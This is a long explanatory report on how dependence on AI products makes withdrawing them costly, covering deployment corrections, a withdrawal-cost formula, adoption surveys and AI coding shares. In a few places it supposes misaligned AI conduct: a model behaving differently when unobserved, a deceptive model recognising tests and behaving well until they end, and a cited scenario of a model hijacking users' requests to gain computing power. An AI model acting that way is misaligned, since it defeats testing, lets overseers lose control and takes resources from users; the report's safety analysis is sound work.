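# How fast dependence on AI products makes withdrawing them costly

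## What withdrawing an AI product means and where its costs come from

Withdrawing an AI product means ending access to a model or service that people already use. Providers do this routinely when they replace old models with new ones, and customers and governments sometimes do it against a provider's wishes. The hardest case is an urgent withdrawal, such as when engineers find a serious fault in a model that millions of people and thousands of companies use. The model might give out dangerous instructions or behave differently when nobody is checking. If it runs on the provider's own computers, the provider can technically switch it off. Whether the provider will do so, and whether customers and authorities will accept it, depends on what everybody loses when the model stops.

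That loss tends to grow the longer a product is in use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model for scientific work, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) observe in *Deployment corrections* that neither had been available long enough for much other software to depend on it. A model that has been used for a year in hospital software and at customer-service desks is harder to pull.

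### Who can withdraw what

A model version is one fixed release of a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, with its own name and behaviour. Its provider can retire it for everyone at once. Customers cannot keep an old copy running, as they could with an ordinary software library. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how open-source applications coped with such retirements, notes that every request fails from the shutdown date.

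An AI product is an application that a person uses or a company buys, such as a chat app or a claims-handling system, and it runs on one or more model versions. The firm that sells the product can close it or keep it running on a different model. The model's provider can also end the product indirectly by cutting off the firm's access to the model. For example, Anthropic's enforcement team can throttle, suspend or terminate an organisation's access if the organisation breaks the usage policy, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI systems in use.

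A provider is the company behind the models. A customer can drop a provider altogether, and a government can bar one from public contracts or from the country. A capability is a kind of work that AI can do, such as writing code, whichever provider's model does it. No one acting alone can withdraw a capability while several companies offer it. This helps users who need a replacement, but it is a problem for a regulator who is worried about the capability itself.

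Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. The Act's definitions for AI systems, on the Commission's *Article 3* page, divide what everyday speech calls "withdrawal" into two actions. Under the Act, withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means taking out of service a system that organisations already have. Most of the cost comes with recall, because only recall takes away a tool that people already have.

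How far a withdrawal reaches also depends on how customers access the model. Many people use the provider's own website or phone app, where the provider can remove a model overnight. Companies more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and receive answers. Others buy access from a cloud company that hosts the model, so a shutdown needs that company's cooperation. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to get a binding commitment in advance from any partner that holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If anyone can download the weights, the provider can't switch off the downloaded copies.

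### Adoption and dependence

Adoption is how many people or organisations use a product, and how often. Dependence is how much worse off they are when it stops and they have to use their best fallback, which may be another model, older software or human work. The two often go together, but one can be high while the other is low.

Kim searched GitHub, a large public host of software code, for changes by which developers moved their applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between 2024 and 2026. About 78% of the applications simply sent written instructions to a standard model and used the reply. Their developers typically added six lines of code to switch models. Another 2% used a fine-tuned model, which the developer had trained further on their own examples. Switching these applications typically added 693 lines, because the extra training does not carry over to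 the retired model's successor.

So the most common way of using a model was also the easiest to move, and the rarest was the hardest. But the fine-tuned group had only 62 code changes, and lines of code are a poor measure of the time spent on testing. The gap was narrower but still wide in a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, with 7 lines for the simple applications and between 224 and 411 for the more elaborate kinds. Kim also counted applications, not the people who use them. Even so, a provider's number of customers is the wrong measure of the damage a shutdown would do.

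### The cost of a withdrawal

A short formula separates the parts of the cost:

W = g × d + M + K

W is the cost of withdrawal to users, g is the daily loss, d is the number of days until a fallback works, M is the one-off cost of migration, and K is the cost of rebuilding lost skills and staff.

The daily loss g is the difference between a day with the product and a day with the best available substitute. However popular the product is, g is small if a rival's model does the job nearly as well, but it is large if the only substitute is a depleted team working by hand. It grows as users hand over more work and more important work. O'Brien and colleagues predicted in 2023 that dependence would worsen as more users adopted the models and put them to more sensitive uses. But g can also fall when competing models catch up, without any effort by the user.

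Some of the daily loss has no obvious price. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which examines the Keep4o movement of GPT-4o users, cites research by Banks (2024) on the closure of a companion chatbot called Soulmate AI. Some users saw the closure as a technical deletion, while others experienced it as the loss of a person or as a death. For the second group, another chatbot is hardly a fallback. No formula exists for adding their distress to a company's lost revenue, so combining the two requires judgement.

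The delay d can in principle be zero, because providers announce most retirements in advance and a customer who moves during the notice period loses no days. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Yet an estimated 82% of the migrations that Kim studied came after the shutdown date, and only 27% of those came within a month of it. In the hand-checked sample, only 40% of the late migrations were repairs to products in service; the rest were planned changes with no reported breakage, or tidying up. Many developers evidently do not prepare even when they have a date. In an emergency they would not have one, so d would depend on whatever standby they had already built and tested.

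Migration, M, covers rewriting instructions and code, testing the replacement, and getting it through security, legal or regulatory approval. It grows with every connection to other software and every adjustment to one model's quirks. It can shrink if developers keep the model easy to replace or if rewriting takes less work. AI coding tools, which could themselves be withdrawn, may already be reducing that work. Of the code changes that Kim matched to a retirement, 43% were labeled as co-authored by an AI assistant, though Kim draws no conclusion from the figure.

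K starts at or near zero, because when an office adopts an AI system, the people who did the work before are still there and know how to do it. K rises as they fall out of practice or leave, and as new staff never learn the task. Unlike g, it does not fall by itself. An organisation has to spend money to keep it down, for instance by having staff do some of the work unaided. The organisation bears K only when it has to fall back on human work, so K goes unnoticed as long as another model can take over.

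The terms affect one another. An office that has lost its experienced staff has a high K and will also wait longer for a working fallback, which raises d. The daily loss also varies, because a backlog can make the tenth day worse than the first. W is therefore more useful as a checklist of where the costs arise than as a precise measure. It also leaves out the provider's losses in revenue, reputation and legal claims, and the harm that a faulty model does if it stays on. Anyone deciding whether to withdraw the model has to weigh W against that harm.

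Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how, when the cost is high, an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system yet find it ever harder to use them because it has no workable alternative. They do not regard this as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions all make an interruption less disruptive. These measures act on g, d and K in the formula, and all of them cost money even when nothing is going wrong.

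### Why it matters that a deployment can be undone

O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why testing before release does not find every problem. The tests are immature, and some failures appear only when a model interacts with other systems or people misuse it in inventive ways. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A model can also become more capable after release, when users connect it to new tools or find better ways to instruct it. If people cannot withdraw the model, they lose a chance to correct what the tests missed, so the decision to release it has to be right the first time.

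David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 the car's design was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were plain, but changing the car also meant changing the other technologies that had developed around it. Collingridge called this growing resistance to change entrenchment.

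Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he argued that people should prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily, and should keep other options open. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw attention to his term "control cost", the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. W is a control cost for AI products.

Croy objected to this advice because keeping a decision correctable costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires a forecast of how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy more modestly recommended making sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct. Croy's objection is sound, but it is weaker for AI models than for the car of 1908, because providers now retire models within a year or two of release, and each retirement gives some measure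 of what a withdrawal costs.

History also gives reason to doubt the strongest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, points out that industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and later cleaned them up. Civil aviation and nuclear power became much safer than critics in the 1970s expected, partly because engineers built in several layers of protection and a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems. The article cautions that such late control works only where the damage is gradual and reversible. It has worked less well for risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and for technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined. General-purpose AI seems to fit both descriptions.

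### The proposal to prepare for withdrawal

In *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Ee and Williams applied this concern to the most advanced AI models. They drew on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents and proposed that developers prepare in advance to restrict or remove a model already in use. The measures range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down entirely, and include limiting how often people can query it, removing features and banning certain uses.

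The milder measures matter because they let most users keep most of the product, which keeps W low. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company learns that people are using its model to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government. It cuts the number of prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. In another, the model is hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. The head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep, because the company's plan gives the team that authority.

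Most of the work comes before any incident. Developers would decide which warning signs trigger a response and who may order it, and would write the right to restrict a model into their contracts. They would also work with customers in safety-critical fields to arrange fallbacks, which could be an earlier model, conventional software or human operators. Making these arrangements in advance lowers d and g and leaves time for testing.

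The paper acknowledged obstacles to withdrawing a model. A careful company that does so may lose customers to a less careful rival. Customers may agree by contract to maintain a fallback and then neglect it, and in some industries a shutdown could cost lives. The paper suggested that limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback for decisions such as launching a nuclear weapon. Its case rested on hypothetical scenarios and experience from other industries, since few widely used AI products had been withdrawn by 2023. It left open, among other questions, what concrete harm withdrawing a model would do and which users would suffer most.

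## How fast people and firms took up AI since 2022

Withdrawing an AI product directly hurts only the people who use it, so adoption limits the damage. Chat assistants have gained users quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by December 2026 more than 1.2 billion people were using it every week. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly, and most people who use it at work still do so for a small part of their week.

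### Chat assistants

OpenAI reports how many people use ChatGPT at least once a week. That number reached 100 million within a year of release, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) cites a company figure of 300 million for December 2024. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, gave figures of 500 million for the end of March 2025 and 700 million for that August (quoted in Willison, 2025). The number was about 900 million in February 2026, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). The News in Data puts it at 1 billion in August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September.

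| Date | Months since release | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 12 | 100 million |
| December 2024 | 24 | 300 million |
| End of March 2025 | 28 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 32 | 700 million |
| February 2026 | 39 | 900 million |
| August 2026 | 44 | 1 billion |
| Late September 2026 | 46 | 1.2 billion |

Growth slowed for a while in early 2026. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026).

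Two rivals reached a billion users sooner after launch, Meta AI in 20 months and Google's Gemini in about 41, but they count monthly users, which is a looser measure. Both come inside products that people already had, such as WhatsApp and Android phones, so their totals include many people who never sought out an assistant. If ChatGPT closed, its users would have other assistants to use. In May 2026, the research firm Sensor Tower applied one method to every app and estimated 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini (Google's own figure was 900 million) and 245 million for Anthropic's Claude, The News in Data reports.

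### People at work

User counts treat a student who asks one question a week the same as an analyst who works with an AI assistant all day, but surveys can distinguish them. Bick, Blandin and Deming ran the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI, which they defined for respondents as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. They added their questions to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64.

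The 2024 results combine two waves with more than 10,000 responses. The respondents come from a commercial panel, which is not a random sample, so the economists set quotas and weights to match the government's labour survey. People who answer surveys online might also be keener on AI than others. A check against a Pew Research Center survey, which sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access, suggests any such bias is small. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29% in the economists' survey about half a year later.

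In the second quarter of 2026, 61.8% of adults said they used generative AI for their job, outside work, or both, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). Among people with jobs, use for work rose from 33.3% to 45.2% over the same period (companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The main survey question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and a second question covers use outside work.

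Regular use is less common. The share of workers who had used AI for their job in the previous week grew from 28.2% to 39.2% between those two quarters, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Daily use rose from about 9% of workers to 12% in the year to November 2025, according to a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). So for every worker who used AI daily, about two more used it in a given week but not every day.

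Other surveys differ on what share of workers use AI, and even on whether that share is rising. The Federal Reserve's household survey of October 2025 found that only one worker in four used generative AI on the job, according to The Washington Times (2026). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* follows three surveys of use at work. Two show use still growing towards 50%, and the third, by Hartley and colleagues, shows a decline.

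### Comparison with the personal computer and the internet

The question about AI at work copies one about computers that the US government first asked in 1984, so the answers can be compared. Bick and colleagues measure time for each technology from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022.

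Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 45% of workers use generative AI for their job, compared with 25% who used a computer for theirs in 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out. The gap is wider when home use is included. Only 20% of adults used a PC at work or at home three years after the IBM PC, and only about 70% did after 22 years. The internet reached 60% in year seven, and generative AI passed that level in half the time.

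The 2024 working paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that people had taken up AI at work as fast as the PC, and put overall use of AI at nearly 40% in late 2024. The version published under the same title in *Management Science* raised that figure to 45% and concluded that AI adoption was faster at work too. The comparison also depends on the starting dates chosen. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make PC adoption look even slower.

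Early PC buyers had to spend a lot of money, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chat assistant for free. Bick and colleagues give this as a likely reason for AI's faster spread outside work, and they warn that equal adoption rates do not imply equal benefits. Low cost also matters for withdrawal, because a person who started using an assistant in five minutes can often switch to another just as quickly, so fast adoption is weak evidence of dependence.

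### Businesses

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups. The share of firms that said they had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services".

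In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about "any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped to about 17%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Census series for all industries, shows the rate rising from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026. For the last two readings, the Bureau asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" to comply with an executive order. The rate fell from 24.6% to 24.2% when the wording changed, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

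Large firms are much more likely to use AI than very small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Bureau's surveys up to early October 2026 that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of firms with at least ten employees. It found that 8% of EU firms used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The survey lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and counts a firm that uses any of them for any purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that only about 4% of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services. The comparable US figure was about 7% in early 2025. American firms therefore seemed to lag behind European ones mainly because the US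 and European surveys asked different questions.

### Why other surveys find far more

Consultancies report much higher numbers. McKinsey found in November 2025 that 88% of its respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one business function. Official statistics for the same few weeks can also differ widely. Allen compared three American surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, Bick and colleagues found that 41% of workers used generative AI, and a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives found that 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that used AI.

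Some of the spread depends on whether a survey counts each firm once or weights firms by number of employees. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but provide 27% of the jobs, while firms with at least 250 make up 0.9% and provide 56%. An unweighted adoption rate therefore mostly reflects small firms, and weighting by employment shifts it toward large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, shows the effect within a single survey, where adoption rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

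That still leaves a large gap to 78%, so the wording and the choice of respondents must matter too. A list of technologies can remind a manager of a tool that a general question would not bring to mind. The St. Louis Fed's economists used the European pattern to predict that 34% of US firms would report AI use for any purpose in early 2025. Months later, only half that share reported it in response to the broader Census question, and the economists suspect that the question's short set of examples still misses some use. Respondents may also be poorly informed or have a reason to claim AI use. About a tenth of the Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI, and Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to say that it does.

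The firm count shows how many businesses, most of them small, would have to respond to a withdrawal. The employment-weighted count is an upper bound on how many people work somewhere that would be affected. The count of workers comes closest to the number who would notice on the day it happened.

### Paying customers

Spending is better evidence of use than survey answers, because customers are unlikely to spend much more on a tool they barely use. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in November from the company's securities filing. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February, it had counted just over 50 million personal subscribers and 9 million paying business users.

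Even so, only about one ChatGPT user in twelve pays. Revenue shows what a product is worth to customers compared with having nothing, not with the next best product. A company that pays Anthropic a million dollars a month might lose very little by moving to a competitor, or might lose weeks of work. Total revenue also doesn't show how concentrated the spending is. Allen notes that a few areas, such as software engineering, could account for much of the demand.

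### What adoption figures leave out

Bick and colleagues came close to measuring g, the daily loss in the withdrawal formula. They asked AI users how many extra hours the previous week's work would have taken without generative AI. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the extra time rose from 1.6% of working hours in 2024 to 2.2% by the second quarter of 2026, The FRED Blog reports. By then, workers were using AI in 6.3% of working hours.

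A saving of 2.2% is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. If all the savings belong to the 39% of workers who had used AI that week, each of them would have needed a little over two extra hours without it. That loss is noticeable but hardly paralysing, and it assumes that every AI model disappears at once. If only one provider's product stopped, the loss would be smaller for anyone who could switch, and many people already use more than one. In the 2024 survey, 28% of adults used ChatGPT, 17% used Gemini and 14% used AI inside other software such as Microsoft's, which adds up to more than the roughly 40% who used any generative AI.

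These estimates rest on people's guesses about a hypothetical week. They also leave out software that calls a model automatically, where a sudden stop may do the most harm. Averages also hide critical steps. If a firm uses AI only to sort incoming claims, the sorting may take up 1% of its working hours, but nothing else can proceed until it is done.

For the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the same economists asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they performed, and which of those AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But the share of people using AI for a task they performed exceeded half for fewer than 3% of tasks. The highest share was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. People used AI less than its suitability would suggest for tasks that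 involve sensitive records or where errors have serious consequences.

For nearly every task, many people still work without AI and could be a fallback if it were withdrawn, though they may not be in the same office as the people who rely on it. The survey doesn't show whether a worker gets occasional help with a task or hands over all of it. Records of chatbot conversations show more of what people delegate, but usually not the user's occupation, so it is hard to work out what share of a job AI now does.

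Effects on jobs and output have been small so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their headcount in the previous six months.

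Danish payroll records are consistent with what the executives reported. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of workers in eleven occupations to administrative data on pay and hours, and found no significant effect of chatbots on either. This is mildly reassuring about withdrawal, since firms that have not cut staff have more people to fall back on. But the data end well before the growth of 2026, and steady headcounts do not show whether staff have kept up the skills they would need without AI.

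### How many months adoption took

The time a product takes to go from a tenth to half of its eventual users helps show how long there is to withdraw it before most of them have adopted it. ChatGPT's eventual number of users is unknown because the count is still rising. If it stays at 1.2 billion weekly users, a straight line between the published counts puts the first tenth at about 13 months after release and half at about 30, a gap of 17 months. If it eventually reaches 2.4 billion, ChatGPT took about 20 months to reach a tenth and 46 to reach half, a gap of 26 months. A regulator who began a two-year inquiry when ChatGPT had a tenth of its eventual users would have finished about seven months after it reached half in the first case, and about two months before in the second.

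Claude grew more abruptly. The News in Data cites estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb that Claude's mobile app had 9 million monthly users in August 2025, 25 months after the consumer product's launch, and 157 million a year later. A product can therefore stay small and easy to withdraw for two years, then become large in less time than many public inquiries take.

Half of American adults were using generative AI by the second quarter of 2025, about 30 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of US firms using AI took almost three years to reach a tenth on the Census Bureau's older question, and was a quarter after four years on its broader one. If that share keeps growing by about eight percentage points a year, it will reach half by early 2030, while firms with at least 250 employees could get there in 2027. Executives in seven countries expect less change. In a mid-2026 survey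 that Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises, only 4% of firms on balance expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

Dependence probably lags behind adoption. St. Louis Fed economists found that workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. The hundreds of millions of people who started using it in 2026 may therefore come to rely on it more, even if the number of users stops growing.

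## AI coding tools and the share of software they write

Several large technology companies now say that AI writes most of their new code. These shares measure how much text the tools produce, so they are a poor guide to how much the companies would lose each day without them. Independent studies of time and output have so far found much smaller effects than the shares suggest.

### From finishing a line to finishing a task

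Code editors have long offered to complete a word, such as the name of a variable. Language models let them suggest whole lines and then longer passages, which the programmer accepts with one keypress or ignores. GitHub previewed Copilot, the best-known such product, in 2021. Google built its own, and by June 2024 its engineers were accepting 37% of the suggestions they saw (Chandra and Tabachnyk, *AI in software engineering at Google*, 2024). From late 2022, programmers could also describe what they wanted to a chat assistant and paste the answer into their files.

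A programmer gives an agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent plans the change, edits the files, runs the tests, looks for the cause of any failure and tries again. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) treats this loop as the difference between agents and "copilot" tools, which respond to one prompt at a time. Anthropic released an early version of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex followed within months. By mid-2026 agents could take on hours of work and hand parts of it to other agents, according to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how its own staff use Claude.

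Programmers took up agents faster than they had taken up line completion. Klotz cites an analysis of 129,000 public GitHub projects, 16% to 23% of which had adopted agents within months of the agents' general release. Agents also open a growing share of GitHub's pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for someone on the project to review and accept them. That share rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, when agents opened 110 million pull requests (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

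In a JetBrains survey, 90% of developers used a coding agent every week, according to *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026). JetBrains sells programming tools, so its respondents may be keener on such tools than most developers. The 2025 survey by DORA, a research programme on software teams, also found that 90% of developers used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day, according to the recruitment firm Second Talent.

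### Five ways to count one month of work

Suppose that in one month, the programmers on a small team type 60,000 characters of code in their editors and accept 40,000 characters of AI suggestions. At 40 characters a line, that is 1,500 typed lines and 1,000 suggested ones.

An agent writes another 17,500 lines. The team merges 7,500 of them into the product, along with all the code from the editors, and leaves the other 10,000 in experiments and one-off scripts. The team merges the code in 50 changes, 10 of which the agent opened.

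Half of the 10,000 merged lines are settings and test data from the agent. The other half are 250 functions, self-contained blocks of code that each do one job. Each function is 20 lines long and was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI.

| Measure | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that the agent opened | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Accepted characters | 40,000 of 100,000 | 40% |
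| Functions that a perfect classifier would attribute to AI | 175 of 250 | 70% |
| Merged lines | 8,500 of 10,000 | 85% |
| All lines in commits, including experiments | 18,500 of 20,000 | 92.5% |

A commit is a set of changes that a programmer or agent saves to the project's history. The count of merged changes is low because the agent made few, large changes. The count of accepted characters excludes the agent's text because it never appears in the editor as a suggestion.

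All five percentages are correct, but none measures how many extra hours the team would have needed without AI. The people might never have written the 10,000 lines of experiments by hand, in which case losing the agent would hurt the team less than the highest figure suggests. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes the same two objections to such figures, that they change depending on how one-off scripts are counted and that nobody knows how to convert them into time saved.

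Google's figures for AI's share of its code vary widely with the definition. Chandra and Tabachnyk divided the characters accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of accepted and typed characters, excluding pasted text, and got 50% in June 2024. In October 2024 the company put AI's share of new code at 25%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's engineers are unlikely to have halved their use of AI in four months, so the two figures almost certainly count different things.

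### An outside estimate from GitHub

Researchers can also estimate the share from finished code, without company records. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. Most of their human examples dated from 2018, before capable models existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. Because both functions in a pair did much the same job, the classifier had to tell them apart by how they were written.

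In the version published in *Science*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) applied the classifier to 5 million functions from 2019 to 2024. The code came from about 100,000 developers in the United States and 60,000 in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. Given one AI-written and one human-written function, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time.

The American share rose from roughly zero in 2020 to 29% at the end of 2024, with jumps after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The share was 23–24% in Germany and France and about 20% in India. The earlier version of the paper put Russia at 15.4% and China at 11.7%. The figure for China may be off because many Chinese programmers use a different host, Gitee.

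Daniotti and colleagues then compared each American developer's output at different levels of AI use. A rise in the share of functions written by AI from zero to 29% was associated with only 3.6% more commits. Senior developers gained 6.2%, while early-career developers, who used AI more, had no detectable gain. If AI caused the increase and the effect works in reverse, removing the tools at the 29% level would have cut commits by about 3.5%.

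This estimate is probably too low. Classifier errors push it down, and experiments that time programmers imply a gain of 6% to 16% at the same level of use. Commits also vary in size and quality. More importantly, the data end just before Claude Code and its competitors came out.

### What the companies report

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a share close to Anthropic's. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* has figures for Snap and Microsoft.

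| Company | Date | AI's share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | Merged lines that the company can trace to Claude | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | about 80% | Code that models wrote or co-wrote | *RSI Is the New AGI* |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | The Decoder |
| Snap | April 2026 | at least 65% | New code that AI generated | TechSpot |
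| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in some projects | TechSpot |

Anthropic explains its figure in the most detail. The share of its code written by AI rose from the low single digits before Claude Code came out to more than 80% about 15 months later. People wrote only part of the remainder, which also includes files that other software generated automatically. When Anthropic's leaders say "90% or more", they also count scripts and experimental code. Fortune (2026) reported that some engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had already put the share at 100% in January.

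For the first half of 2026, Meta set a target for 65% of the engineers on some teams to use AI for more than three quarters of the code they committed, according to internal documents that TechSpot describes. Such targets can inflate measured AI use with work that a company would lose nothing by stopping. In NPR interviews that Michigan Public (2025) carried, some software engineers described pressure to please their managers by making up work that appeared to use AI.

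Estimates for the wider industry are lower. Second Talent reports that the analytics firm GitClear and the toolmaker GitKraken analyzed 623 million code changes and found measurable AI assistance in about a quarter of commits. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that no one has measured the industry-wide share.

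### What slows down when the tool stops

Code written by an AI model runs without further contact with that model. A payroll program that Claude wrote would still pay the staff if Anthropic closed. But software that sends requests to a model while it runs can fail if that model is withdrawn, whether a person or an AI wrote the software.

But programs need constant repair and adaptation. Klotz cites the common estimate that running, maintaining and improving a program account for 60–80% of its lifetime cost. A company that builds software with agents owns the code, as Klotz points out, but relies on an outside supplier for much of its ability to change that code.

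People are poor judges of their own speed, so it is hard to estimate how much new work would slow without AI tools. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. If that estimate were accurate, losing the tools would reduce the median respondent's output by about three quarters. Anthropic believes the true effect was somewhat smaller, partly because of research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

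METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers (16, according to Fortune). The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

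These developers would therefore have worked slightly faster without the tools, while believing they had lost something valuable. How strongly users resist a withdrawal depends on the loss they expect, which can differ from the actual loss. But the trial was small and covered expert programmers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025.

METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). If the 18% estimate is right, the returning developers' tasks would take about 22% longer without AI, but both intervals include no effect. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

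### Developers who would not work without AI

According to METR, its repeat study went ahead and collected more than 800 tasks from 57 people. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* presented the sampling problem as evidence of dependence, reporting that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to take part. More developers than before did decline to join, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. METR judged that this affected a minority of developers and tasks. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

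Turning down $50 an hour shows that a developer strongly prefers to work with AI, but not that they can't work without it. The participants had a median of ten years' experience and had agreed to do about half of their tasks without AI, although one of them finished none of those tasks.

The refusals matter for estimating the daily loss because the people who expect to lose the most are the most likely to be missing from the data. One participant avoided submitting tasks that, by their own guess, would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. If the guess is right, losing AI makes such tasks take ten times as long, a slowdown that is largely missing from METR's averages.

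Evidence from companies also suggests that withdrawing AI coding tools would reduce finished software less than it would slow coding. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted the tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but only part of the gain turned into more finished software. With agents, the delay moved to code review, where colleagues check a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. A firm that lost its agents would produce less code, but fewer changes would be waiting for review.

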